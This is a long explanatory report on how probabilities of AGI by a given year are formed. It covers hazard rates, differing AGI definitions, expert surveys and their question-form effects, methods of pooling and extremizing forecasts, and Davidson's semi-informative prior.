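# Forecasting AGI by a fixed year: how allowing for unforeseen obstacles changes the probability

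## What does a probability of AGI by a given year claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Forecasters usually give a probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, called the target year, such as a 30 percent chance by the end of 2030 or an even chance by 2043. Some reach this probability by judgement. Others build a quantitative model, and its unadjusted distribution is called the model output. Many forecasters then lower the probability to allow for unforeseen obstacles. A deliberate reduction for this reason, or to allow for errors in the model, is called a conservative adjustment. What the forecaster believes after making it is called the all-things-considered forecast.

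No forecast of AGI by a given year has yet had an outcome that everyone accepts. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI already exists. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such claims premature in a September 2026 Financial Times interview, summarised in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls*. Readers need to know what a forecast claims before they can judge whether an adjustment improves it.

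### Reading the number

Suppose that at the start of 2027, a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived earlier. This 10 percent is the hazard rate. The chance that AGI arrives in 2028 is 9 percent (0.9 × 0.1), because there is a 10 percent chance that it arrives in 2027 instead. Adding up each year's chance, calculated this way, gives the cumulative probability, which is the probability that AGI has arrived by a given date.

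| Year | Hazard rate | Chance that AGI arrives in this year | Cumulative probability at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| 2029 | 10% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| 2030 | 10% | 7.3% | 34.4% |
| 2031 | 10% | 6.6% | 41.0% |
| 2032 | 10% | 5.9% | 46.9% |
| 2033 | 10% | 5.3% | 52.2% |

A quicker way to calculate the last column is to multiply together the chances of getting through each year without AGI and subtract the product from one. For the end of 2030, that gives 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4 percent. The same method works when the hazard rate changes from year to year.

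The median date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is in 2033 here. The most likely single year is 2027, although the forecaster is 90 percent sure that AGI will not arrive that year. The same forecast could therefore be reported as "2027 is the most likely year for AGI", "AGI unlikely by 2030" or "AGI expected by 2033". If the hazard rate rose over time, the most likely year would be later. The cumulative probability also need not reach 100 percent. Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance of ever arriving, for example, has no median date.

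"By 2030" may mean before the start of 2030 or before the end of it. In the example, the probability is 27.1 percent on the first reading and 34.4 percent on the second.

### What counts as AGI

Legg's forecasts show how much the probability depends on the definition of AGI. He separates minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He was still comfortable with that figure in September 2026. By late November he had raised it to 65 percent, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, amid a run of AI-assisted scientific results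 that outsiders had only partly checked. The magazine refers to AGI before 2028 without specifying minimal AGI, but his earlier 50 percent was for minimal AGI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from a panel of AI experts, surveyed in April and May 2026 using a much harder definition. A commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is nearer 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5).

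The two forecasts are compatible, because a system could do what most people can do years before it beat the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and engineers at their work. But the difference in definitions does not explain the whole gap. In December 2025 Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, or around 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI comes in 2028. The median panellist gave AGI only a 25 percent chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. Legg's full AGI requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI, though it has no price condition, so he and the panel seem to disagree about the speed of progress as well as the definition of AGI.

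Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). His standard for AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of people, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. He thought it was five to ten years away. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasted that answer with one Hassabis gave at Stanford a few months later, "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". By October, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three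 Years* (2026).

Here the date changed a lot while the definition stayed roughly the same. The October account still requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, though it leaves out the physical ones. It also includes a test of whether a system trained on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity. Exame describes a different test, with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905. None of the three dates is a probability. "Two to three years" might be a median with a little room around it or a range that Hassabis is nearly sure of, which are very different claims.

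Wording can matter even within a single survey. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016, asked them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation would be automated. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50 percent dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was even larger in the previous round, at 2047 against 2116. Reframing the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report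 from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked.

Some people think AGI already exists under a lenient definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which would make the probability of AGI by 2030 100 percent. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and asked for clearer milestones.

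This report defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used a similar definition but also set a limit on cost. This report's definition is stricter than Legg's minimal AGI and, unlike Hassabis's definition of January 2026, does not require physical skill. Where a forecast below uses a different definition, we state it alongside the forecast.

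### Three kinds of obstacle

Some obstacles are already in the model. In the Davos interview, published in full as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis guessed that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs. He named continual learning (picking up new knowledge after training), better memory, and better long-term reasoning and planning. A forecaster who agrees can give each breakthrough a waiting time and include the delays in the calculation. The delays then lower the model output, and a forecaster who lowers it again for the same obstacles counts them twice.

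A forecaster may also leave out known obstacles, usually war and regulation. For instance, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated when artificial superintelligence (a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task) would arrive, "conditional on no government or self-imposed slowdown and precluding catastrophes". Its median was 2039. This is a conditional forecast, which holds only if the stated events do not occur. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* contrasts an ordinary forecast of whether the Democrats will win an election with a conditional forecast of how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

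Anyone who repeats Sentinel's 2039 forecast without its condition makes a stronger claim than Sentinel did. Turning it into an unconditional forecast requires estimating how likely the excluded events are and how likely AGI is to arrive by the target year if they happen. Neither probability can safely be set to zero. According to CNA, in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for a slower release of the most advanced models, and Legg thought the idea "worth considering".

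Which group an obstacle falls into depends on the model as much as on the obstacle. One possible obstacle is a shortage of training data. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that there was some truth in this worry, but that developers could still get more from existing data and designs. A model that tracks the supply of data can include the shortage, but if a model extends a line through past test scores, the forecaster must either allow for the shortage separately or declare it outside the forecast.

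The remaining obstacles are unknown unknowns, factors the forecaster has not identified that affect the outcome. They are therefore missing from both the model and the list of exclusions. Nobody can give a current example, since naming one would make it a known obstacle, but it is possible to say where one might arise. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher lists fourteen common mistakes. The first is to assume that AI research is just hill-climbing, meaning steady small improvements on what already works. If progress at some point needs a different kind of step, a forecast that extends the present trend does not account for the delay.

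Unidentified factors, such as a cheap new training method, can also bring AGI forward. This is the main reason a forecaster needs an argument for only adjusting the probability downward. If she fears that the whole model is worthless, she also has to decide what she would believe without it, and that belief is her fallback distribution.

### Deep uncertainty

In the table's example, suppose a forecaster knows only that the hazard rate lies between 5 and 20 percent a year. The probability of AGI by the end of 2030 then lies between 18.5 and 59 percent. This range reflects ordinary uncertainty about the rate, but every value in it assumes that the rate stays constant.

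Suppose two colleagues disagree with the first forecaster, and with each other, about how the process works. One holds that the hazard rate is zero until somebody solves continual learning. The other expects it to rise every year as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research. Widening the first forecaster's range would not turn her model into either of theirs. This is deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it.

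A forecaster can still get a single probability for 2030 by giving each model a weight and averaging the results. Many forecasters do this and consider it legitimate, since anyone who must act has to weigh the possibilities somehow. The difficulty is choosing the weights. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts against the weather, but Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts on which to calibrate. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. So a figure of 34 percent may coherently state one person's belief without showing how much it would change if a different competent person had chosen the weights.

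### Two meanings of "conservative"

In writing about when AGI will arrive, "conservative" most often means slow to claim that it will come soon. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, sides with "the more conservative" Hassabis, the one who said five to ten years. A forecaster who cuts a probability from 50 to 35 percent to allow for unforeseen obstacles is conservative in this sense.

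The word can also mean careful to prepare in case AGI comes soon. An engineer's conservative estimate of the load on a bridge, for example, is a high one. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for early AGI much as they plan for a major terrorist attack, without waiting for agreement on how likely it is. The two kinds of caution can move a published number in opposite directions. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. When someone gives a date with that aim, a reader cannot tell how much of it is forecast and how much is warning.

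A person can consistently hold both attitudes, for example by giving AGI by 2030 a probability of 10 percent and still wanting an emergency plan for it. From here on, "conservative" means slow to claim that AGI will come soon, unless otherwise noted.

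## How is expert judgement turned into a probability for a year?

The most direct way to get a first figure is to ask people who work on AI. But few of them have a probability for the end of 2030 ready, and the number newspapers report is usually calculated in several steps from answers to other questions. The AI Impacts surveys are the best place to follow these steps, because the group publishes its questions and data. It has run four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions.

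### Who answers

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to every researcher who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year and whose contact details it could find. Of the roughly 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) analyses these replies together with 738 from the 2022 round, which covered only two of the six venues.

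The response rate in 2023 was 15 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The group paid respondents and sent many reminders. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little chance to accept or refuse because of their views on the dangers of AI. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were still only 84 percent as likely as average to respond. They expected human-level machines sooner than others did, so a balanced sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

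Portfolio reports that the latest round, from December 2024, went to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. It thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. If those researchers are as optimistic as their employers, the survey's forecast dates are later than the average for the whole field.

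Even a good sample of AI researchers may not be good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill, and AI Impacts tells readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

### One forecast, two question forms

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than AGI as defined here, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to cost less than human workers. But respondents only have to judge whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone will use them.

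Respondents also have to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional. A reader can therefore lower the figure to allow for a war that stops research without counting that risk twice. Lowering it for technical difficulties might count them twice, because respondents were free to take those into account.

AI Impacts gives half of the respondents three dates and asks for the probability of HLMI by each (the fixed-years form). It gives the other half three probabilities and asks how many years it will take to reach each (the fixed-probabilities form). It assigns the forms at random, and each person sees the same form throughout. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers from 2023 and found these medians for HLMI:

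| Form | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | Probability within 10 years | 10% |
| Fixed years | Probability within 20 years | 30% |
| Fixed years | Probability within 40 years | 50% |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until the probability is 10% | 5 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until the probability is 50% | 20 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until the probability is 90% | 50 |

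The typical researcher gave HLMI a 30 percent chance by 2043, twenty years after the survey, on the fixed-years form and a 50 percent chance on the fixed-probabilities form. Researchers were randomly assigned to the forms and the groups were large, so the difference almost certainly comes from the form. Grace and colleagues found that the 50 percent point was 34 years away (about 2057) for people asked about fixed years and 17 years away (about 2040) for people asked about fixed probabilities. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

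The effect also appears outside HLMI questions. When AI Impacts asked about automating the work of retail salespeople, people who were given the year and asked for the probability gave a median of 50 percent by 2043. About 85 percent of those who were given that probability and asked for the year named an earlier date.

The fixed-years form directly gives the probability needed for a target year, but the form of a question may influence the answer. Someone who sees ten, twenty and forty years may take them as a hint about the sensible range, and someone who has to name a date for 90 percent may name one even if she doubts that HLMI will ever come. Adamczewski also mentions the possibility that researchers have no stable opinion on the matter.

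The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years in the 2023 round. Besides the difference in wording, Grace and colleagues note that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume undisrupted science. They also note that before respondents give a date for all occupations, they estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. That exercise may make them think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. Both questions tell respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues write that the occupations figure requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay, but only if many respondents overlooked that instruction.

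Some surveys use a simpler question that does not yield a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. In the poll, 22.3 percent thought that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. These groups make up 66 percent of respondents, but that share is not the probability they gave to AGI within five years. If every respondent had put that probability at 55 percent and picked the period containing their median date, the share would have been 100 percent.

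### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts did not ask about 2030 in the 2023 round. To get a probability for that year, or to combine answers from the two forms, an analyst has to turn each person's three answers into a curve that covers every year.

Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, the shape *k* and the scale *θ*. The probability density at *t* years from the survey is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*). When *k* is greater than 1, the density starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Increasing *θ* stretches the curve over a longer period. For each respondent, they add up the density to get the cumulative probability at each of the three dates, then square the difference between each probability and the respondent's answer. They choose the curve with the smallest sum of squares.

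The median answers in the table can serve as an example if each set is treated as one person's answers. For the fixed-probabilities answers (10 percent at 5 years, 50 percent at 20 and 90 percent at 50), the best curve has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 16 years. It comes within a percentage point of all three answers and gives about 15 percent at seven years, or October 2030. For the fixed-years answers (10, 30 and 50 percent at 10, 20 and 40 years), the best curve misses each answer by two or three points and gives about 8 percent for October 2030. Changing only the form of the question, from fixed probabilities to fixed years, therefore roughly halves the probability for this near date.

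The gamma distribution always reaches 100 percent eventually, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. Some respondents seem to have expressed this view by giving enormous numbers. The mean answer to the question about 90 percent was 457,000 years, although the median was 50.

The other weakness is that a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit is bad, the method tends to match two of the answers closely and ignore the third, which is always the one at 10 or 90 percent. One respondent put HLMI or a similar milestone at 90 percent within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Squaring the differences allows this because it treats a gap near 100 percent the same as an equal gap near 50 percent, even though near 100 percent the gap can separate a one in ten chance of missing the date from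 one in several thousand. He tried a better measure of fit, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly. Neither changed the combined result much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Pooling the curves

The last step is to combine the individual curves, of which there were 1,714 for HLMI in 2023. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of the curves' probabilities. The pooled forecast was 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. Adamczewski reports two more points on the pooled curve, 20 percent by 2031 and 80 percent by 2110. The 2031 figure implies a little under 20 percent by 2030.

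That is higher than the 8 or 15 percent that came from the median answers, because a few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. Suppose five forecasters give AGI by the end of 2030 probabilities of 1, 5, 10, 30 and 60 percent. The median is 10 percent, but the mean is 21 percent, which is higher than three of the five forecasts.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 60 percent becomes 1.5 and 1 percent becomes about 0.0101. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, which is 0.131. Dividing 0.131 by 1.131 converts it back to a probability of 11.6 percent. The table also shows what happens if the most sceptical forecaster changes her answer from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

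| Method | 1, 5, 10, 30, 60% | 0.01, 5, 10, 30, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.6% | 4.9% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who believes that one of the five experts has the correct model but has no idea which. It hardly changes when a sceptic lowers her probability a hundredfold. The geometric mean of odds falls sharply, which is an advantage if the sceptic has good reasons for such a small number and a drawback if she is overconfident. If any expert answers 0 percent, the geometric mean is zero, regardless of the other answers.

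Adamczewski explains that this rules out the geometric mean of odds for the AI Impacts data, because many respondents answered 0 or 100 percent. It becomes usable if the analyst first replaces extreme answers with milder ones. He found that when every answer below 10 percent was raised to 10 and every answer above 90 percent was lowered to 90, the geometric mean of odds was close to the mean of probabilities. The same is true of the invented answers, whose geometric mean of odds is 19.7 percent once the 1 and the 5 are raised to 10. He thinks adjusting the answers this much implies a lot of distrust in the respondents, half of whom AI Impacts had specifically asked for their 10 and 90 percent dates.

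The method may matter less when forecasters disagree less. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted gamma curves to one group's AGI forecasts and combined them using the geometric mean of odds. He got a 28 percent probability of AGI by 2030 and 59 percent by 2050, and called these "pretty similar" to the group's results from another method.

One can also average dates instead of probabilities, but the mean date is useless when a few people have answered with hundreds of millions of years. The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over dates or probabilities. Adamczewski chose it for that convenience, with very little confidence that it was an improvement. He also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving the two sets equal weight. His pooled forecast from the 2023 data was 20 percent by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.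 The published 50 percent date for HLMI from the same survey was 2047, 26 years earlier than his.

Readers rarely see this range of results. Adamczewski checked twenty academic articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for tasks or occupations, and six of those gave only the date for tasks, which is much earlier than the one for occupations.

The pooled curve also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. The band that Grace and colleagues drew around it represents uncertainty about the average, and it is narrow because there were so many respondents. In Adamczewski's merged data, the middle half of experts gave probabilities ranging from 1 to 60 percent for automation by 2048.

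### How the survey dates have moved

The four rounds produced these 50 percent dates. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues.

| Round | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts uses the same questions and method in each survey, so changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves. Question form can't explain the drop in the estimated time to HLMI between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 estimate, which combined both forms, was 37 years. A year later, even the estimate from the fixed-years form, which gives later dates, was 34 years.

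Forecasts can look stable from one survey to the next even when people who answered both have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of a new group of researchers and of people who had also answered in 2016. The new group gave a 50 percent date of 2060, close to the 2016 result. Those who answered both times moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

As an indirect check on the HLMI date, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and 93 years from the question about all occupations. This favours the HLMI date over the occupations date. However, the same people supplied both the direct forecasts and the estimates of progress,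 and one area can reach human level long before AI as a whole does.

The December 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they do not reflect the models released in 2025 and 2026.

### A median that assumes arrival by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

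Without the assumption, the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so these dates are not the years by which the panel thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance.

The unconditional probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional one reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens after 2050, and by around 2063 at the latest if no year after 2050 is more likely than the year before it. If the experts had given AGI only a 45 percent chance of arriving before 2100, the conditional median could still have been 2050, but the unconditional probability would not have reached 50 percent this century.

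For the same reason, the superforecasters' date of 2047 does not show that they think AGI is more likely in the near term than the experts do. If they gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving before 2100, their probability of AGI by 2047 would be 30 percent, and if they gave it an 80 percent chance, that probability would be 40 percent.

Even the 40 percent for experts is only approximate, because it multiplies two medians that may belong to different people. Imagine a panel of three:

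| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24.0% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20.0% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24.0% |

The medians of 80 and 50 percent match LEAP's and multiply to 40 percent, but the median panellist gives AGI by 2050 a 24 percent chance. If the answers in the middle column had been 50 percent for A, 70 for B and 30 for C, the median chance would have been 47.5 percent. The safe procedure is to multiply each person's two answers and then pool the results.

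Going from 50 to 40 percent in this way only restores the possibility that AGI will not arrive this century, which the question had set aside. It is not a conservative adjustment, because it makes no separate allowance for unforeseen obstacles. But a forecaster who then subtracts more for such obstacles may count some doubts twice, since the panel's missing 20 percent already covers every reason the experts had for doubting that AGI will arrive this century, including any general sense that something might go wrong.

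### Extremizing

The pooling methods described so far give a number within the range of the individual forecasts. Some analysts then push that number away from 50 percent, which is called extremizing. They convert the probability to odds, raise the odds to a power greater than one, and convert back. For instance, a pooled forecast of 20 percent has odds of 0.25. Raising these to a power of 1.5 gives odds of 0.125, which is a probability of 11.1 percent.

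The argument for extremizing is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50 percent. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if AGI will not arrive by the target year as if it will, and moves to 20 percent. Any average of their forecasts is also 20 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 16 to 1 against, or 5.9 percent. Extremizing with a power of 2 gives the same answer, because it squares the average forecast's odds of 4 to 1 against.

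If the two forecasters had read the same paper, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 20 percent would be correct. The right power therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. People who forecast AGI follow much the same models, benchmarks and papers, so the case for a large power is weak.

Extremizing can work with or against a conservative adjustment, depending on the target year. The next table compares the effect of applying a power of 1.5 to the pooled HLMI forecast from 2023 with that of a simple conservative adjustment, which reduces every probability by a tenth.

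| By | Pooled forecast | Extremized | Reduced by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 11.1% | 18% |
| 2047 | 50% | 50.0% | 45% |
| 2110 | 80% | 88.9% | 72% |

Extremizing and the conservative adjustment both lower the probability for years before the median date. For years after it, extremizing raises the probability and the conservative adjustment lowers it, because extremizing concentrates the probability around the same median date while the conservative adjustment makes that date later. In Adamczewski's comparison on the AI Impacts data, switching from the mean to the median has an effect similar to extremizing, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones in the late years.

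Even for 2031, where both changes lower the probability, the reasons for them conflict. Extremizing makes sense if the pooled forecast is underconfident because each person has hedged for evidence that somebody else holds, while an allowance for model error makes sense if the forecast is overconfident because everyone may have missed the same thing. A forecaster who applies both to a 20 percent forecast ends up at 10 percent and should be able to explain how the original forecast was both underconfident and overconfident.

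Pushing the combined forecast away from 50 percent also assumes that the forecasters started from 50 percent. In the example they did, so an answer of 20 percent meant that each had found evidence against AGI by the target year. If they had started from 5 percent, the same answer would mean that each had found evidence in favour, strong enough to multiply the odds by 4.75. With two separate pieces of evidence, the odds would be 1/19 × 4.75², or about 1.19, and the probability would be 54 percent. The same two forecasts can therefore give a combined probability of 6 percent or 54 percent, depending on what the forecasters would have believed before they looked at any evidence about AI.

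## What probability is left if the detailed models are set aside?

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field. They have not succeeded, and ambitious research usually takes a long time. A forecaster who trusts neither the surveys nor any account of how AI works still knows these facts, and in March 2021 Davidson published a way to turn them into a probability. He imagined someone who had been in isolation since 1956 and learned each year only how much research and computing power went into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. He then asked how likely that person should think AGI is by a given year.

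He called the answer a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability a person holds before looking at some body of evidence, which here means everything about what AI systems can do and how they do it. His definition of AGI requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same task.

### Counting failures

The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Laplace studied this kind of problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. If the first *n* trials all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is then 1/(*n* + 2). The years 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66.

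The chance that all sixteen trials from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81. The probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20 percent.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, since using monthly instead of yearly trials would have raised the ten-year figure to 99 percent.

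He therefore replaces Laplace's starting assumption with one that has two adjustable numbers. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success in the first year. The second is the number of virtual successes, *v*, and the larger it is, the less later evidence changes the estimate. Together they define a beta distribution, in which the density at each value of *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1) and the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A failure has probability 1−*p*, so each failed year multiplies the density by 1−*p*, which adds one to *b* and leaves *a* unchanged. So *a* acts as a count of successes and *b* as a count of failures, and their starting values represent imaginary observations from before the first trial.

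Setting *a* to *v* and the mean to *f* makes the starting total *v*/*f*. After *n* failures the total is *v*/*f* + *n*, and the chance of success in the next trial is

*v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*) = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1.

With an *f* of 1/100, a century of failure lowers the chance for the following year to 1/110 if *v* is 10, 1/200 if *v* is 1, and 1/1,100 if *v* is 0.1. Davidson finds the first drop too small and the last too large. He prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

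His preferred *f* of 1/300, with *v* at 1, implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort and an even chance within 299. After 64 years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/364. The same cancellation as before gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 percent, by the end of 2036. Lowering *v* to 0.5 would only reduce this to 3.6 percent.

### Why the figure falls while AI advances

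If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, and ten trials will remain before the end of 2036. The probability is then 10/379, or 2.6 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *f*, with *v* at 1.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021 | By 2036, with failures to 2020 | By 2036, with failures to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 19.8% | 12.3% |
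| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 1/3,064 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

For an *f* of 1/300, nearly all of the fall comes from having six fewer years in which AGI could arrive. Six more years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370. If the target year also moved six years later, the probability would hardly change. The chance of AGI within the next sixteen years is 4.2 percent at the end of both 2020 and 2026.

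The calculation leaves out AI's recent progress. Each year without AGI counts as one failure, whether systems improved enormously or not at all. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were plainly well short of AGI. Someone who sees the progress since then as strong evidence that AGI is close will think the omission now makes those probabilities too low.

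The table also shows that seventy years of failed attempts, a common argument for long timelines, barely lower the yearly chance of AGI if that chance started low. If *f* is 1/1,000, the failures up to 2020 only reduce it from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2036 a 1 percent chance because of these failures must have thought in 1956 that it would probably take many centuries. The failures do rule out great optimism, since with *v* at 1, the chance for 2021 could not exceed 1/65, however easy AGI had seemed at the start.

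### Choosing the first-trial probability

The result depends almost entirely on *f*. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are groups of cases similar to the one being forecast.

| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
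| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists eleven scientific and technological achievements in the class he finds most informative, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would make *f* about 1/76 and the probability of AGI by 2036 about 10 percent, given failure through 2020. But a list of achievements leaves out the fields that failed. In his cautious reading, Davidson tries to correct for this by assuming only a 25 percent chance of success in a century, which gives *f* = 1/300.

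The limit of 1/130 is based on the assumptions that history has had two developments as transformative as AGI would be, and that the chance of another in any year depends on the amount of technological progress that year. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, because AI Impacts had measured how often mathematicians resolve them, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

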